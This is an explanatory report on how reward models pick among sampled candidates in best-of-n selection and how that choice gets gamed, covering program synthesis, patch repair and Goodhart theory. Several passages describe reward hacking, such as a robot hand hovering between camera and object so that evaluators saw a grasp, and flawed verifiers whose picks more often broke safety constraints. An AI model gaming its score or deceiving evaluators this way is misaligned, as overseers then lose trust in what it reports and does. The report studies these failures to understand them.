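# Reward models that choose among candidate outputs, and how their choices are gamed

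## How a reward model chooses among candidates

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a generative system, such as a language model, without changing the system. The generator produces n candidates for one request, a reward model scores each one, and the user receives the candidate with the highest score. A reward model is a learned function that takes a request and an output and returns a score, which should be higher for better outputs. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) mentions that the score may represent human preference, or correctness in mathematics and coding tasks.

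Selection matters most when the request contains little detail. A person may describe a program with one worked example or a few tests, or ask for advice in a single line. Such a request is a sparse specification, and many outputs that behave differently will satisfy it. Choosing the output the person meant requires information from outside the request.

### One example, three functions

Suppose a user wants a function on lists and specifies it with one example, in which the input [3,1,2] gives 3. A generator offers three candidates that all return 3 for this input, so all three meet the specification. They return different outputs for a second input, [5,9].

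| Candidate | Output for [3,1,2] | Output for [5,9] |
|---|---|---|
| Largest element | 3 | 9 |
| First element | 3 | 5 |
| Length of the list | 3 | 2 |

If the user supplied the right output for [5,9], that would settle the choice. Without it, running the candidates on [3,1,2] again can't distinguish them. A fourth function, which always returns 3, fits too. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) states the general problem that infinitely many programs agree with any finite set of examples and diverge on other inputs.

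Chan and Cotterell take a Bayesian approach. Each program has a prior probability, which is its plausibility before any examples are seen. An example eliminates the programs that contradict it and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. If the prior gives 6% to "largest element", 3% to "first element" and 1% to "length", and all three fit the example, their weights are still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 afterwards. "Largest element" is a sensible guess, but the preference for it comes entirely from the prior. They use a language model as the prior and ask the user for further outputs until one group of equivalent programs holds more than half of the probability. They prove that this procedure ends with a wrong group exactly when some group with more prior weight than the right one remains after all the questions. Users who want an unusual program therefore depend more on the questions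 than users who want a common one.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo-editing task in which Alice wants to blur every face in her collection except her own and supplies one edited photograph as the example. Programs that blur everyone but Alice, everyone who is not smiling, or everyone who is not blonde all reproduce that edit. A question about an imaginary photograph separates these programs, much as [5,9] separates the three functions. In the imaginary photograph, Alice stands beside a smiling person with dark hair and a blonde person who is not smiling.

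The alternative to asking is to rank the consistent programs and take the "simplest" or "most likely" one, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis. Best-of-n selection takes this second approach, whether a designer wrote the ranking by hand or a system learned it from data.

A ranking can also rest on an assumption about how people pick examples. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) contrasts a literal reading, which favours no consistent program over another, with a pragmatic reading, which favours the program that a helpful user would have illustrated with the given example. Suppose a user shows [3,1,2] with the output 3, which fits "length", "largest" and "first", but could have shown [5,2] instead. For "length", [5,2] would have been much clearer, because only "length" returns 2 on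 that list. Showing [3,1,2] therefore counts against "length". With equal priors, its probability drops from 33% to 24%, while "largest" and "first" rise to 38% each, and only unequal priors could break the tie between them.

### From request to choice

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write best-of-n as an algorithm of five lines. In words it comes to this:

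1. The user sends a request.
2. The generator produces n candidates, each an independent draw from its distribution of possible outputs.
3. The reward model assigns a score to each candidate, given the request.
4. The system returns the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest.

In the list example with n = 4, the generator might produce "largest element" twice, "first element" once and "length" once. If the reward model scores these functions 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the user receives "largest element". If the user wanted the length, the procedure has failed even though every step ran as designed.

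The generator produces the candidates, and the reward model chooses among them. If none of the four is right, even a perfect reward model can't choose a right one. A larger n raises the chance that the pool contains a good candidate, though each extra candidate tends to add less than the one before.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, a score that can be computed, from the true or gold reward, which is how good the output really is by the standard people care about. This report calls them the proxy score and true quality. Selection uses only the proxy score, so it improves true quality only as far as the two agree among the highest-scoring candidates. Good agreement on average outputs does not guarantee agreement among those candidates.

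### Where the scores come from

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A labeller sees two outputs for the same request and marks the better one, and a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into predictions of such verdicts. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(labeller prefers A to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

In the list example, "largest element" scores 2.0 and "first element" scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives 0.82. The reward model in effect predicts that about four in five labellers would prefer "largest element".

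Training adjusts the model so that it assigns higher probability to verdicts like the recorded ones. The usual loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual verdict (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If the labeller preferred "largest element", the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller preferred "first element", which the model gave a probability of only 0.18, the loss is about 1.70, and training changes the two scores more, and in the opposite direction. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that produces one number after the last word of the text.

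The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both does not change its result. A score of 2.0 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same request. The labels are also relative. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct, since the labeller may have chosen the less wrong of two wrong answers.

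A reward model can also be trained to predict whether an answer is correct, if the right answers to the training problems are known. Such a model is called a learned verifier, and Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained what is now the standard example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They took about 7,500 school-level arithmetic problems, generated 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one. From these labels, the verifier learned to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the system generated 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest probability.

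A verifier's loss is computed separately for each solution. If the verifier gives 0.9 to a correct solution, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the solution is incorrect, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the verifier's output is meaningful on its own, at least if it is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten solutions scored 0.9 are correct.

Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning but still count as correct in the training data. The verifier therefore learns a slightly different criterion from the one a teacher would apply. Some later systems, called process reward models, learn from labels on each step of the reasoning. Others prompt an existing language model to act as the judge, without special training. Any of these can score the candidates in best-of-n.

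### How a wrong candidate wins

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking when the criterion is a reward or a score.

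The definition depends on behaviour, not motive. A "length" function returned to someone who wanted the largest element meets it as well as the flipped block does, even though the function was just one of four draws. A wrong candidate can come out on top in two ways, which call for different evidence and remedies.

A bad output can win by accident, because every reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others, and picking the highest score favours the overrated ones. Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimated the item's value, so the winner overpays. The risk grows with the number of candidates, n. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong but scoring above every right answer. The chance that at least one such candidate is present, and therefore that a wrong answer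 wins, is 18% with ten candidates and 87% with a hundred, even though the generator is no worse and the scorer makes the same errors at the same rate.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, produced this effect on purpose in simulated robots. Their robot policy turned camera images and instructions into short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each candidate and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers left the policy unchanged and put errors only into the verifier, for instance by adding noise of about ten centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. Because they introduced these errors afterwards, the policy could not have learned to exploit them. In a task of handing over a soda, the success rate fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75.

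That figure is uncertain because it comes from ten episodes per setting, in a task the researchers chose for its strong effect. Across all 60 cases and three kinds of error, safe completion still rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, while a perfect verifier reached 49.8%. The flawed verifier therefore achieved roughly half of the available gain, and safe completion fell only in some settings. In a narrower test that reveals more about the mechanism, Khattar and colleagues reused the same saved decisions and allowed only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that actually broke a safety constraint rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

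A common intuition is that a reward model overrates some outputs because its scores are unreliable for outputs unlike those in its training data, and a larger pool contains more of these. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from this intuition. Shallow checking may also contribute. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifiers worked well even when much smaller than the generator, and suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse signs of a good solution and do little real checking. In their experiment, accuracy rose until about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall.

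A generator trained to earn high scores may also have learned to produce outputs that the scorer rates highly by mistake. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that researchers trained on human feedback to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, since training strengthened a movement that drew approval. But the generator now produces the fault repeatedly rather than at random, so even a single sample, with no selection, may contain it.

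The practical difference between selection and training is that selection leaves the generator unchanged, while training against the score alters the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes best-of-n as using the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". Lambert describes a similar method, rejection sampling, which also generates and scores candidates but counts as training because it then fine-tunes the generator on the winners. Selection does change the mix of outputs that reach the user, and the size of that change can be measured with the KL divergence, which expresses the distance between two distributions.

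A reward model that works well for choosing among candidates can work poorly for training, and vice versa. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, since picking the top output depends only on the ranking. As a training signal, however, the same model can do worse than a less accurate one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Deployed systems can easily combine selection and training, because the generator that supplies the candidates has often already been trained against a similar reward model.

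### Outputs that a program can check

A computer can check some outputs by running a program on tests, verifying a formal proof line by line, or comparing a numerical answer with the known one. A program that accepts or rejects outputs this way is a checker. Advice, essays and research plans have no such checker, so a person or a model has to read and judge them. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Checkability is a matter of degree, however. Chan and Cotterell observe that one can compare two programs on any single input by running them, but no finite number of runs certifies that they agree on every input. A program that goes wrong on 1% of inputs still has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly drawn tests. A correct final number can come from faulty reasoning.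 A valid proof establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down, and that statement, like a set of tests, may not capture everything they meant. A program can also check parts of an essay, such as its word count and whether each quotation appears in its source, but a reader still has to judge the quality of the argument.

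## Experiments on programs specified by a few examples or tests

Researchers can mark a ranker's choice right or wrong only if they know which program the user intended. In experiments on small programs, they take a task with a known solution, give the system one example or a set of tests, and compare the program it chooses with the solution. In most of these studies, the candidates came from a search through a small programming language, and nobody had trained the generator against the ranker. The studies therefore show how often a wrong program wins by accident, before any generator has learned to exploit the score.

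### Ten million programs for one spreadsheet entry

FlashFill, a feature of Excel 2013, completes a column after the user has typed an entry or two. It searches for a program made of string operations, which copy part of the input, insert fixed text and join the pieces. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wants "Mr." in front of each name in a column and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The "M" has to be fixed text, because "Roger" contains no M. The "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text, a copy of the last letter of "Roger", or a copy of the first letter in lower case. FlashFill finds more than 1,000 expressions that take this "r" from the input and more than 10,000 that produce "Roger", so over ten million programs fit the single example. Every program that copies the "r" is wrong, and one that copies the first letter in lower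 case would turn the next name, Simon, into "Ms. Simon".

A simple rule, such as treating short pieces of output as fixed text, doesn't solve the problem. That rule would give the right result here, but for another user who wants "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser", it would turn "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson". Singh and Gulwani instead scored each program by a weighted sum of features and learned the weights from data. The features include the length of a piece of output, whether its neighbours are fixed text, whether copying it changes upper case to lower case, and how often the operations involved occur in practice.

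FlashFill stores the alternatives for each piece of the output separately, so 1,000 ways of making one piece and 10,000 ways of making another take up 11,000 entries instead of ten million complete programs. Singh and Gulwani chose features that let the system find the highest-scoring combination directly from these entries, using a method similar to those used to find the shortest route on a map.

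The training labels required no one to read programs. Each training task came with several examples. A program that fitted all of them counted as correct, and a program that fitted one but failed another counted as incorrect. For each example, the loss compares two numbers, the highest score of any incorrect program and the highest score of any correct one. It adds 1 if the incorrect program is ahead and subtracts 1 otherwise. (Singh and Gulwani used a smooth approximation of this count, because the training method needs a gradient.)

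Placing one correct program first is enough because the user receives only one program, and any correct program gives the right output on the remaining rows. Suppose three correct programs score 5, 1 and 0, and three incorrect ones score 4, 3 and 2. If the loss compared every correct program with every incorrect one, six of the nine pairs would be in the wrong order, and training would change the weights to fix them. Under Singh and Gulwani's loss, the weights need no change because the highest score, 5, belongs to a correct program. The weights therefore don't have to produce high scores for the many odd ways of writing a correct program.

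The learned ranking needed fewer examples than an earlier hand-written ranking that favoured the smallest and simplest program. Across 175 tasks from the Excel product team and help forums, the average number of examples a user had to supply fell from 4.17 to 1.48. In one random split that kept 123 tasks for testing, the learned ranking solved 91 (74%) from a single example, while the hand-written ranking solved none. With all five available examples, the hand-written ranking still failed on 72 tasks and the learned ranking on four. The learned ranking added an average of about 20 milliseconds of computation per task.

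Simplicity alone was evidently a poor guide to what spreadsheet users meant. It is less clear how well the learned weights would work on unfamiliar kinds of request, because the training and test tasks came from the same collection.

### Ranking programs by what they do

In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani (2017) report that Microsoft refused to ship FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from one example. They also describe an error in PROSE, a software library that grew out of FlashFill and similar systems. A user typed "Dr. Rebecca" next to "Rebecca", and PROSE produced "Do. Oliver" for "Oliver". The chosen program took the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of "Rebecca", so it used the "o" from "Oliver" in the same place. PROSE's ranking penalised fixed text and favoured copying from the start of the input. Both preferences suit most tasks, but together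 they selected the wrong program here. Learning the preferences instead of tuning them by hand did not help as long as the ranker used only the text of the programs.

The program's execution trace, the record of the steps it runs, contains better evidence. The wrong program reads the first letter of "Rebecca" and then the whole name, so it reads that letter twice. Intended programs seldom read overlapping parts of the input. Ellis and Gulwani used three yes-or-no features of the trace, which record whether the extracted parts overlap, repeat or lie side by side. A penalty for overlap was enough to reject "Do. Oliver".

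The system also runs each candidate on the rest of the column. In one task, the user turns "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". The simplest program adds a bracket to every entry, so it turns a later entry, "[CPT-115]", into "[CPT-115]]". The system summarises each candidate's outputs as patterns, such as "[CPT-" followed by digits and one bracket. Candidates lose points if their outputs need many patterns, or if the user's example ends up in a small group that resembles few of the others. The user doesn't have to provide more examples for this check, because the unfilled rows are already in the spreadsheet.

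The experiments covered 447 string tasks and 488 tasks of extracting tables from text. The ranker chose among up to 1,000 candidates for each task, and a task counted as solved only if every output was right.

| Information used for ranking | String tasks solved | Text extraction tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Execution trace | 46.1% | not used |
| Program text | 57.9% | 49.9% |
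| Outputs | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| All of these | 83.5% | 69.2% |

These figures are for tasks the ranker had not seen in training. Ranking by program text had solved 77.9% of the string tasks in training, so it lost 20 percentage points on new ones, while ranking by outputs lost less than two. Preferences about a program's text seem to depend more on the training tasks than preferences about its outputs. PROSE solved 76.4% of the string tasks and 65.8% of the extraction tasks, but its designers had tuned it on those same tasks.

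The percentages measure only how well the ranker selects, because Ellis and Gulwani added examples to each task until a correct program appeared among the 1,000 candidates. Under that condition, accuracy rose with the number of candidates considered. But longer lists took more time to produce, with 1,000 string programs taking about three seconds and a single program less than half a second.

### Patches that pass every test

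Program repair uses tests in place of examples. The system receives a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It generates many small code changes, called patches, and looks for one that makes every test pass. A patch that passes every test is called "plausible", whether or not it is correct. A plausible but wrong patch is a false positive of the test suite.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, built a repair system called Prophet, which ranks the patches before it tests them. They collected 777 patches that human developers had written for eight open-source projects. When Prophet repaired a program from one of those projects, they left that project's patches out of the training data. The model assigns each candidate patch a probability proportional to

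(1 − β)^r × e^s.

Here r is the changed statement's position in a list of statements suspected of being faulty. Statements that failing tests run often and passing tests run rarely come first. The constant β lies between 0 and 1, so the first factor is smaller for statements further down the list. The score s is a weighted sum of the patch's features, and training chooses weights that make the human patches probable. Some features describe the kind of change and the code around it. Others describe how the patch and the original program use a variable, but leave out its name so that the features apply across projects.

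Prophet then tests the patches from most to least probable and returns the first one that passes every test. If time allows, this gives the same result as best-of-n among all the patches that pass.

One repair concerned the interpreter for the programming language PHP, which sometimes printed an error message when it should not have. The correct patch adds a condition to the statement that prints the message. Another patch uses the same condition to exit the function before its result is set. That patch is wrong, but it passes all 6,957 tests because the test that exposed the fault doesn't check the result. Prophet ranked it below the correct patch. In the human patches, developers rarely inserted an early exit before a statement that assigns a value, and Prophet's learned weights penalise such exits heavily.

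Long and Rinard evaluated Prophet on 69 faults in eight large programs. For 19 of the faults, the patches it could generate included a correct one. For 15 of those 19, the first patch to pass the tests was correct. Their earlier system, SPR, searches the same patches in an order set by hand-written rules, and its first passing patch was correct for 11. When the patches were searched in random order, the first passing patch was correct for seven.

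Prophet found at least one plausible patch for 39 of the 69 faults, but its first plausible patch was wrong for 24 of them. For 20 of those, no correct patch was available. A better ranker couldn't have repaired those 20 faults, although a system that declined to answer would have avoided the wrong patches.

### What happened when the search grew

The obvious remedy is to generate a wider range of patches. Long and Rinard (2016) tested this in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. They ran both systems with 16 search spaces, where a search space is the full set of patches a system can generate. They varied the number of suspect statements from 100 to 2,000 and allowed more elaborate conditions and replacement expressions. They limited each run to 12 hours.

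Correct patches were rare in every setting. For 45 of the 69 faults, none of the search spaces contained one, and no fault had more than four correct patches. Wrong patches that passed every test were common. With the original search space, Prophet found 2,849 test-passing patches for the 24 faults that were repairable in at least one setting, and 25 of them (under 1%) were correct.

Stronger tests made plausible patches much more likely to be correct. The PHP interpreter has 8,471 tests, while none of the other seven programs has more than 773. For PHP, 18 of 285 plausible patches were correct, compared with 7 of 2,564 for the other programs.

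Enlarging the search space more than tenfold brought correct patches for five more faults within reach, but both systems then repaired fewer faults.

| System and search space | Faults with a correct patch available | First plausible patch correct | Wrong plausible patch came first | No plausible patch within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, original | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
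| SPR, original | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

In the largest space, the systems do worse because they spend more time on patches that fail the tests and encounter more wrong patches that pass. Another of the 16 settings separates these causes. It kept the original 200 suspect statements and only allowed richer conditions, such as "less than" where the original allowed only "equal" and "not equal". Correct patches were still available for 19 faults, and Prophet never ran out of time on any of them. But its successes fell from 15 to 11, and in all four additional failures a wrong patch passed the tests first. SPR stayed at 11, so the loss depends on the ranker as well as the tests.

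Long and Rinard also calculated what a developer would gain by reading up to ten plausible patches per fault. Outside PHP, a developer following Prophet's order would find a correct patch for five faults, compared with about two if the patches came in random order. For PHP, the figures were 11 and about 10. Learning from human patches therefore helped most where the tests were weak, because weak tests left more to the ranking.

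The evidence comes from 24 faults and two systems that share most of their machinery. Long and Rinard built the systems and also judged the patches, though every correct patch matched the developers' own fix, which made judging easier. Earlier repair systems showed a similar pattern on a longer version of the same list of faults. For example, only five of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct.

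These systems make patches from a fixed set of templates, such as adding a condition or replacing a variable. Nobody had rewarded the generator for passing tests, yet it still produced many wrong patches. Language models that write code are sometimes trained with that reward, so the proportions found here may not hold for them.

### Inferring intent from the choice of example

A ranker can read an example pragmatically by considering why a helpful user chose it over others. This gives the ranker evidence that is absent from both the program and its outputs. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four patterns for strings of 0s and 1s. Each cell in the table below gives the probability of the pattern under a literal reading and then under a pragmatic one. "Any 1s" includes the case of no 1s.

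| String shown | Exactly one 0 | 0s, then one 1 | Two 0s, then 1s | 0s, then any 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 → 0.82 | – | – | 0.50 → 0.18 |
| 01 | – | 0.50 → 0.74 | – | 0.50 → 0.26 |
| 001 | – | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.33 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 00 | – | – | – | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The string 01 fits two patterns. A user who meant "0s, then one 1" could have shown 01 or 001. A literal reader would recover that pattern from 01 with probability 0.50 and from 001 with probability 0.33, so a user who picks examples in proportion to these probabilities shows 01 with probability 0.50 / 0.83, or 0.60. A user who meant "0s, then any 1s" had four strings to choose from, including 00, which identifies that pattern with certainty. This user shows 01 with probability 0.50 / 2.33, or 0.21. Scaling 0.60 and 0.21 to sum to 1 gives the 0.74 and 0.26 in the table.

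The full calculation is slow because its running time grows with the square of the number of programs. Pu and colleagues prove that, for a single example, one fixed ranking that doesn't depend on the example gives the same order, once programs that contradict the example are excluded. This works because, within each row of the table, every pattern that fits has the same literal probability, so the pragmatic order depends only on the column totals, with the smallest total first. The totals are 0.50, 0.83, 0.33 and 2.33, so "Two 0s, then 1s" ranks highest whenever it fits, and "0s, then any 1s" ranks lowest.

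When a user gives several examples, the order of two programs can depend on which examples were given, so a fixed ranking is only an approximation. Pu and colleagues built such a ranking by simulating many exchanges between a user and a synthesizer, a system that produces programs, and fitting a single ranking to the results. In one version, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a small neural network on the simulated rankings, treating them like labellers' verdicts.

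Eight people then tried to convey patterns to the system by giving examples. The system found the right pattern in 93.75% of cases with the ranking and in 65.63% with the literal reading. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* used the same reasoning to choose training examples for a neural network in a larger language of patterns. With 11 participants and 340 patterns, this network was 22.8 percentage points more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen examples. It matched a network trained further on examples people had written.

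Participants in both studies had to communicate a target pattern, so they had a reason to pick informative examples. A spreadsheet user often just fills in the first row, whatever it contains. That choice of example may reveal little about the program the user wants, and a ranker that treats the choice as informative could pick the wrong program.

### Asking the user instead

A system can also rely less on ranking by asking the user about an input that separates the candidates, as in the photo-editing task with Alice. Barnaby and colleagues review several ways of choosing that input. SampleSy picks the question whose least helpful answer would remove the most programs. If 100 candidates split by output into groups of 50, 30 and 20 on one input and into groups of 90 and 10 on another, SampleSy asks about the first, because any answer removes at least 50. Other systems use a logical solver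 to construct an input on which the programs differ. This works well for numbers and short strings but is hard to extend to photographs.

Many of these methods choose from a fixed list of inputs and stop when the remaining programs agree on all of them, even though the programs may still differ on other inputs. Typing the right output can also be laborious, such as when it is a large table.

Barnaby and colleagues propose an alternative called Socrates, which asks multiple-choice questions about behaviour. For example, it might ask whether, when a table has several rows for the same user, the result should have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row. To build a question, Socrates finds a condition on the input under which many pairs of candidates behave differently. It groups the candidates by what they do under that condition, merges the groups into a few answers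 of similar size, and looks for a short description that separates each answer from the others. A language model then puts the question into ordinary English.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, structured data files, photo editing and image search. It found the intended program every time. Two earlier methods that ask for outputs found it in 77.5% and 76.2% of the table and data file tasks, and another found it in 85.5% of the image tasks. Most of the earlier methods' failures came from the fixed list of inputs. When the questions ended, the remaining programs gave the same outputs for every input on the list, and the method picked one of them at random.

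In this test, a program that always answered correctly replaced the user. Barnaby and colleagues measured human errors in a separate study of 18 computer science students, who correctly answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.1% of the requests for an output. Average response times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds respectively.

A wrong answer permanently removes the intended program, so the risk of losing it grows with each question. Socrates needed between four and six questions on average. If mistakes were independent, a user who is right 88.5% of the time would answer four questions without an error in 61% of sessions, and a user who is right 64.1% of the time would do so in 17%. The perfect score therefore depends on a user who makes no mistakes, though the method would probably still have an advantage over asking for outputs.

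Barnaby and colleagues also made sure that the candidates included the intended program. The number of candidates per task ranged from about 50 for tables to about 1,100 for photo editing. If the intended program is missing, the answers can lead only to a wrong program or to none. Small programming languages make it practical to list the candidates and compare their behaviour. In general-purpose code the candidates can't all be listed, and a system that samples a few dozen programs may miss the intended one.

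## What theory predicts when the highest score wins

Drawing more candidates from a language model produces more good outputs, but it also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Several groups have worked out mathematically which effect dominates, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the reward model's errors.

### How far selection moves the outputs

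Each output the generator could produce has a percentile u, between 0 and 1, when all outputs are ranked by proxy score. A single random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The winner of n candidates falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u by n × u^(n−1). With 16 candidates, selection makes outputs at the very top 16 times as likely and outputs at the median about 1/2,000 as likely.

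The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this factor over the outputs that users receive. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the winner, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. It grows slowly, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates takes 60 times the computation but adds only about four nats.

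The formula is exact if no two candidates ever tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a generator has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, from 0.5 to 1, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and keeps growing as candidates are added.

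Beirami and colleagues also prove a bound on this gap. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 100 candidates and no output likelier than one in ten million, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts, since the same one is almost never sampled twice, but it can be badly wrong for one-word answers or very short programs.

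The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so a scorer that assigned random numbers would shift the distribution of outputs as far as a perfect one. The winner's win rate against a fresh sample doesn't depend on the quality of the scores either, if the same reward model is the judge. Without ties, the winner scores higher with probability n/(n + 1), which is 94% for 16 candidates. A large shift or a high win rate of this kind is therefore not evidence that the outputs improved.

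The factor by which best-of-n multiplies an output's probability is more informative, because it never exceeds n. If one output in 10,000 has a serious fault, best-of-100 returns a faulty output at most 1% of the time, however high the reward model scores it.

### The winner's curse in numbers

To say anything about true quality, we need a model of the errors. The simplest one treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality:

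score = true quality + error.

Suppose both parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner's score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5.

Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.8, and the other 1.8 is error. A perfect scorer would have picked a candidate with a quality of 2.5. Each candidate's error averages zero before selection, so the winner's 1.8 of error comes entirely from choosing the highest score, an effect called the winner's curse.

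| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's true quality rises in every row, and selection captures 71% of the possible gain each time. A worse scorer captures less. If the error's standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, the winner of 100 candidates would have a true quality of only 0.8, but adding candidates would still help.

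In this model, the winner's true quality never falls on average as the pool grows, because a larger pool raises the winning score and a higher score always means higher average quality. The winner's curse explains why the winner falls short of its score, but it can't by itself explain why the winner of 1,000 would be worse than the winner of 100. That requires average quality to be lower among the highest-scoring outputs than among those with somewhat lower scores, which can happen if very large errors are too common or if the errors depend on quality.

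### When large errors are common

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Wealth and financial returns are examples. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary. With two normally distributed quantities, a large sum is more likely to come from both being fairly large.

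Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this to reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider all outputs that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise, which closely resembles best-of-n with a growing pool. If the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of these outputs falls back to the generator's average, even though their scores are very high. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

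Suppose, for example, that 10% of candidates are good, with quality 3, and the rest have quality 0. Suppose also that the error in the reward model's score exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x².

| Score threshold | Candidates that reach it | Good candidates among them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 6 | 64% |
| 10 | 1 in 91 | 18% |
| 30 | 1 in 880 | 12% |
| 100 | 1 in 9,900 | 11% |

A good candidate needs an error of 1 to reach a score of 4, and a bad one needs an error of 4, which is 16 times rarer. To reach 100, the good candidate needs an error of 97 and the bad one needs 100. Those errors are almost equally likely, so a quality advantage of 3 hardly matters. If the error had a standard normal distribution instead, 99.8% of the candidates scoring above 4 would be good, and that share would keep rising at higher scores.

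Kwa and colleagues prove a matching result for error with thin tails, which shrink faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do. If the error is independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of outputs scoring above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Their results on training also show that a small KL divergence from the original generator does not rule out hacking. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence stays close to zero, because it only has to produce the extreme outputs slightly more often.

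To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings also looked normal, while Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

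These tests make heavy tails look unlikely for these two models. But they measure scores rather than errors, and a sample of 16,000 contains little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues also note that they could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

For training, they suggest a bounded reward as protection, since a bounded quantity can't have a heavy tail. This doesn't help best-of-n, which picks the top-ranked candidate. Squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order leaves the same candidate on top, so the bad candidates in the example above would still win.

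### When errors depend on quality

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is doubtful. If a reward model overrates long or confident answers, and those answers are more often wrong, its errors are largest where quality is low. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate independence. They suspect this is why quality declines in experiments, even though the scores they examined had thin tails.

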